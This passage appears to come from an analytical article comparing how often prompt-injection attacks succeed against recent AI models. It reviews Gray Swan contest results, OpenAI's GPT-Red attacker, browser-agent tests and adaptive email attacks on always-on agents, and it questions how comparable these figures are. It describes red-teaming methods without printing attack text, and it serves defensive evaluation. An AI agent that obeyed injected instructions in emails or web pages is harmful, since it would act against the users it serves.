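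| Claude Opus 5 | Later Gray Swan test, Anthropic's report | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Later Gray Swan test, Anthropic's report | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Later Gray Swan test, OpenAI's report | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Later Gray Swan test, OpenAI's report | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injections | Per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injections | Per attempt | 0.21% |

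The clearest comparisons are between two models in the same report. Attacks succeeded about a third as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier. From Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell by a similar factor on the Gray Swan test, and eighteenfold when the attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained for the purpose. Progress was uneven, though, since Sol had hardly improved on GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%).

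Comparisons between reports are much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, with 15 attempts in each. The attacks or settings must have differed, so the reports don't show exactly how much safer Opus 5 is than Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

Even the ranking of the models can change with the test. Anthropic reports that Sol was the most robust version of GPT-5.6. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol (3.77%) than against the less capable Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

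The type of agent matters at least as much. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attackers usually succeeded against the agent that operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that attacks on browser agents without safeguards succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The safeguards around the model therefore provided much of the protection in the finished Opus 4.8 product.

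The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample, attackers might succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. Opus 4.8 had also reached zero successful attacks in one configuration, so this result is a smaller advance than the headline suggests.

### A fast improvement on an easier test

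Progress on image classifiers has been much slower. The best robust model's failure rate on attacked CIFAR-10 images has fallen only from about a third to a quarter since late 2020, while the Gray Swan attack success rate against Claude fell by almost two-thirds in two months.

But the two tests measure different things. AutoAttack computes new attacks against each image classifier. OpenAI's Gray Swan test uses 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026, where people developed them against earlier models. A new model may resist those attacks and still fail against new ones written for it, as happened with Gemini 2.5.

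Developers may also have trained on similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the complete attack data for its own models and for the open models. Sharing this data helps with defense, but it makes good results on later attacks from the same contests harder to interpret. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so the 0.21% doesn't show how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

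OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents that run on Astra, are more convincing because some of the attacks were adaptive. In the simpler test, each of 100 runs delivered 334 harmless emails and 166 attack emails written by an internal version of GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the adaptive test, GPT-Red revised an email after seeing the agent's replies and tool calls, then tried again on a fresh copy of the agent. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, even though the attacker knew the agent's tools and its rules for asking the user.

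The 2,638 attempts came from only 100 chains of revisions, and attempts within a chain resemble each other. With no successes in 100 independent chains, the true success rate per chain could still be about 3%. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges some known vulnerabilities remain but considers them hard enough to exploit that it could release the product.

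Google DeepMind's cooperating agents had far more success against another recent model, Gemini 4 Argon. They broke it in 34% of scenarios, though the attacks had harmless goals and no outside defenses to overcome. Until the same attacker tests all these models, it will be unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the attacks.

### Can injection ever be fully mitigated?

David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". The 2026 results don't refute him, because he expects developers to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. He argues that a parameterized query blocks every text an attacker could type into the form, while a language model has only a low failure rate on the texts someone has tried.

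How much that difference matters depends on what the agent can do. An attack success rate of 2% within 15 attempts may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies for a user to check, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that can pay any account without approval. David C advises organizations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk, and to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection.

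He also thinks the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Programmers first described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when websites depended on databases and few had protected against it. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of data leaks. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design those products with prompt injection in mind.
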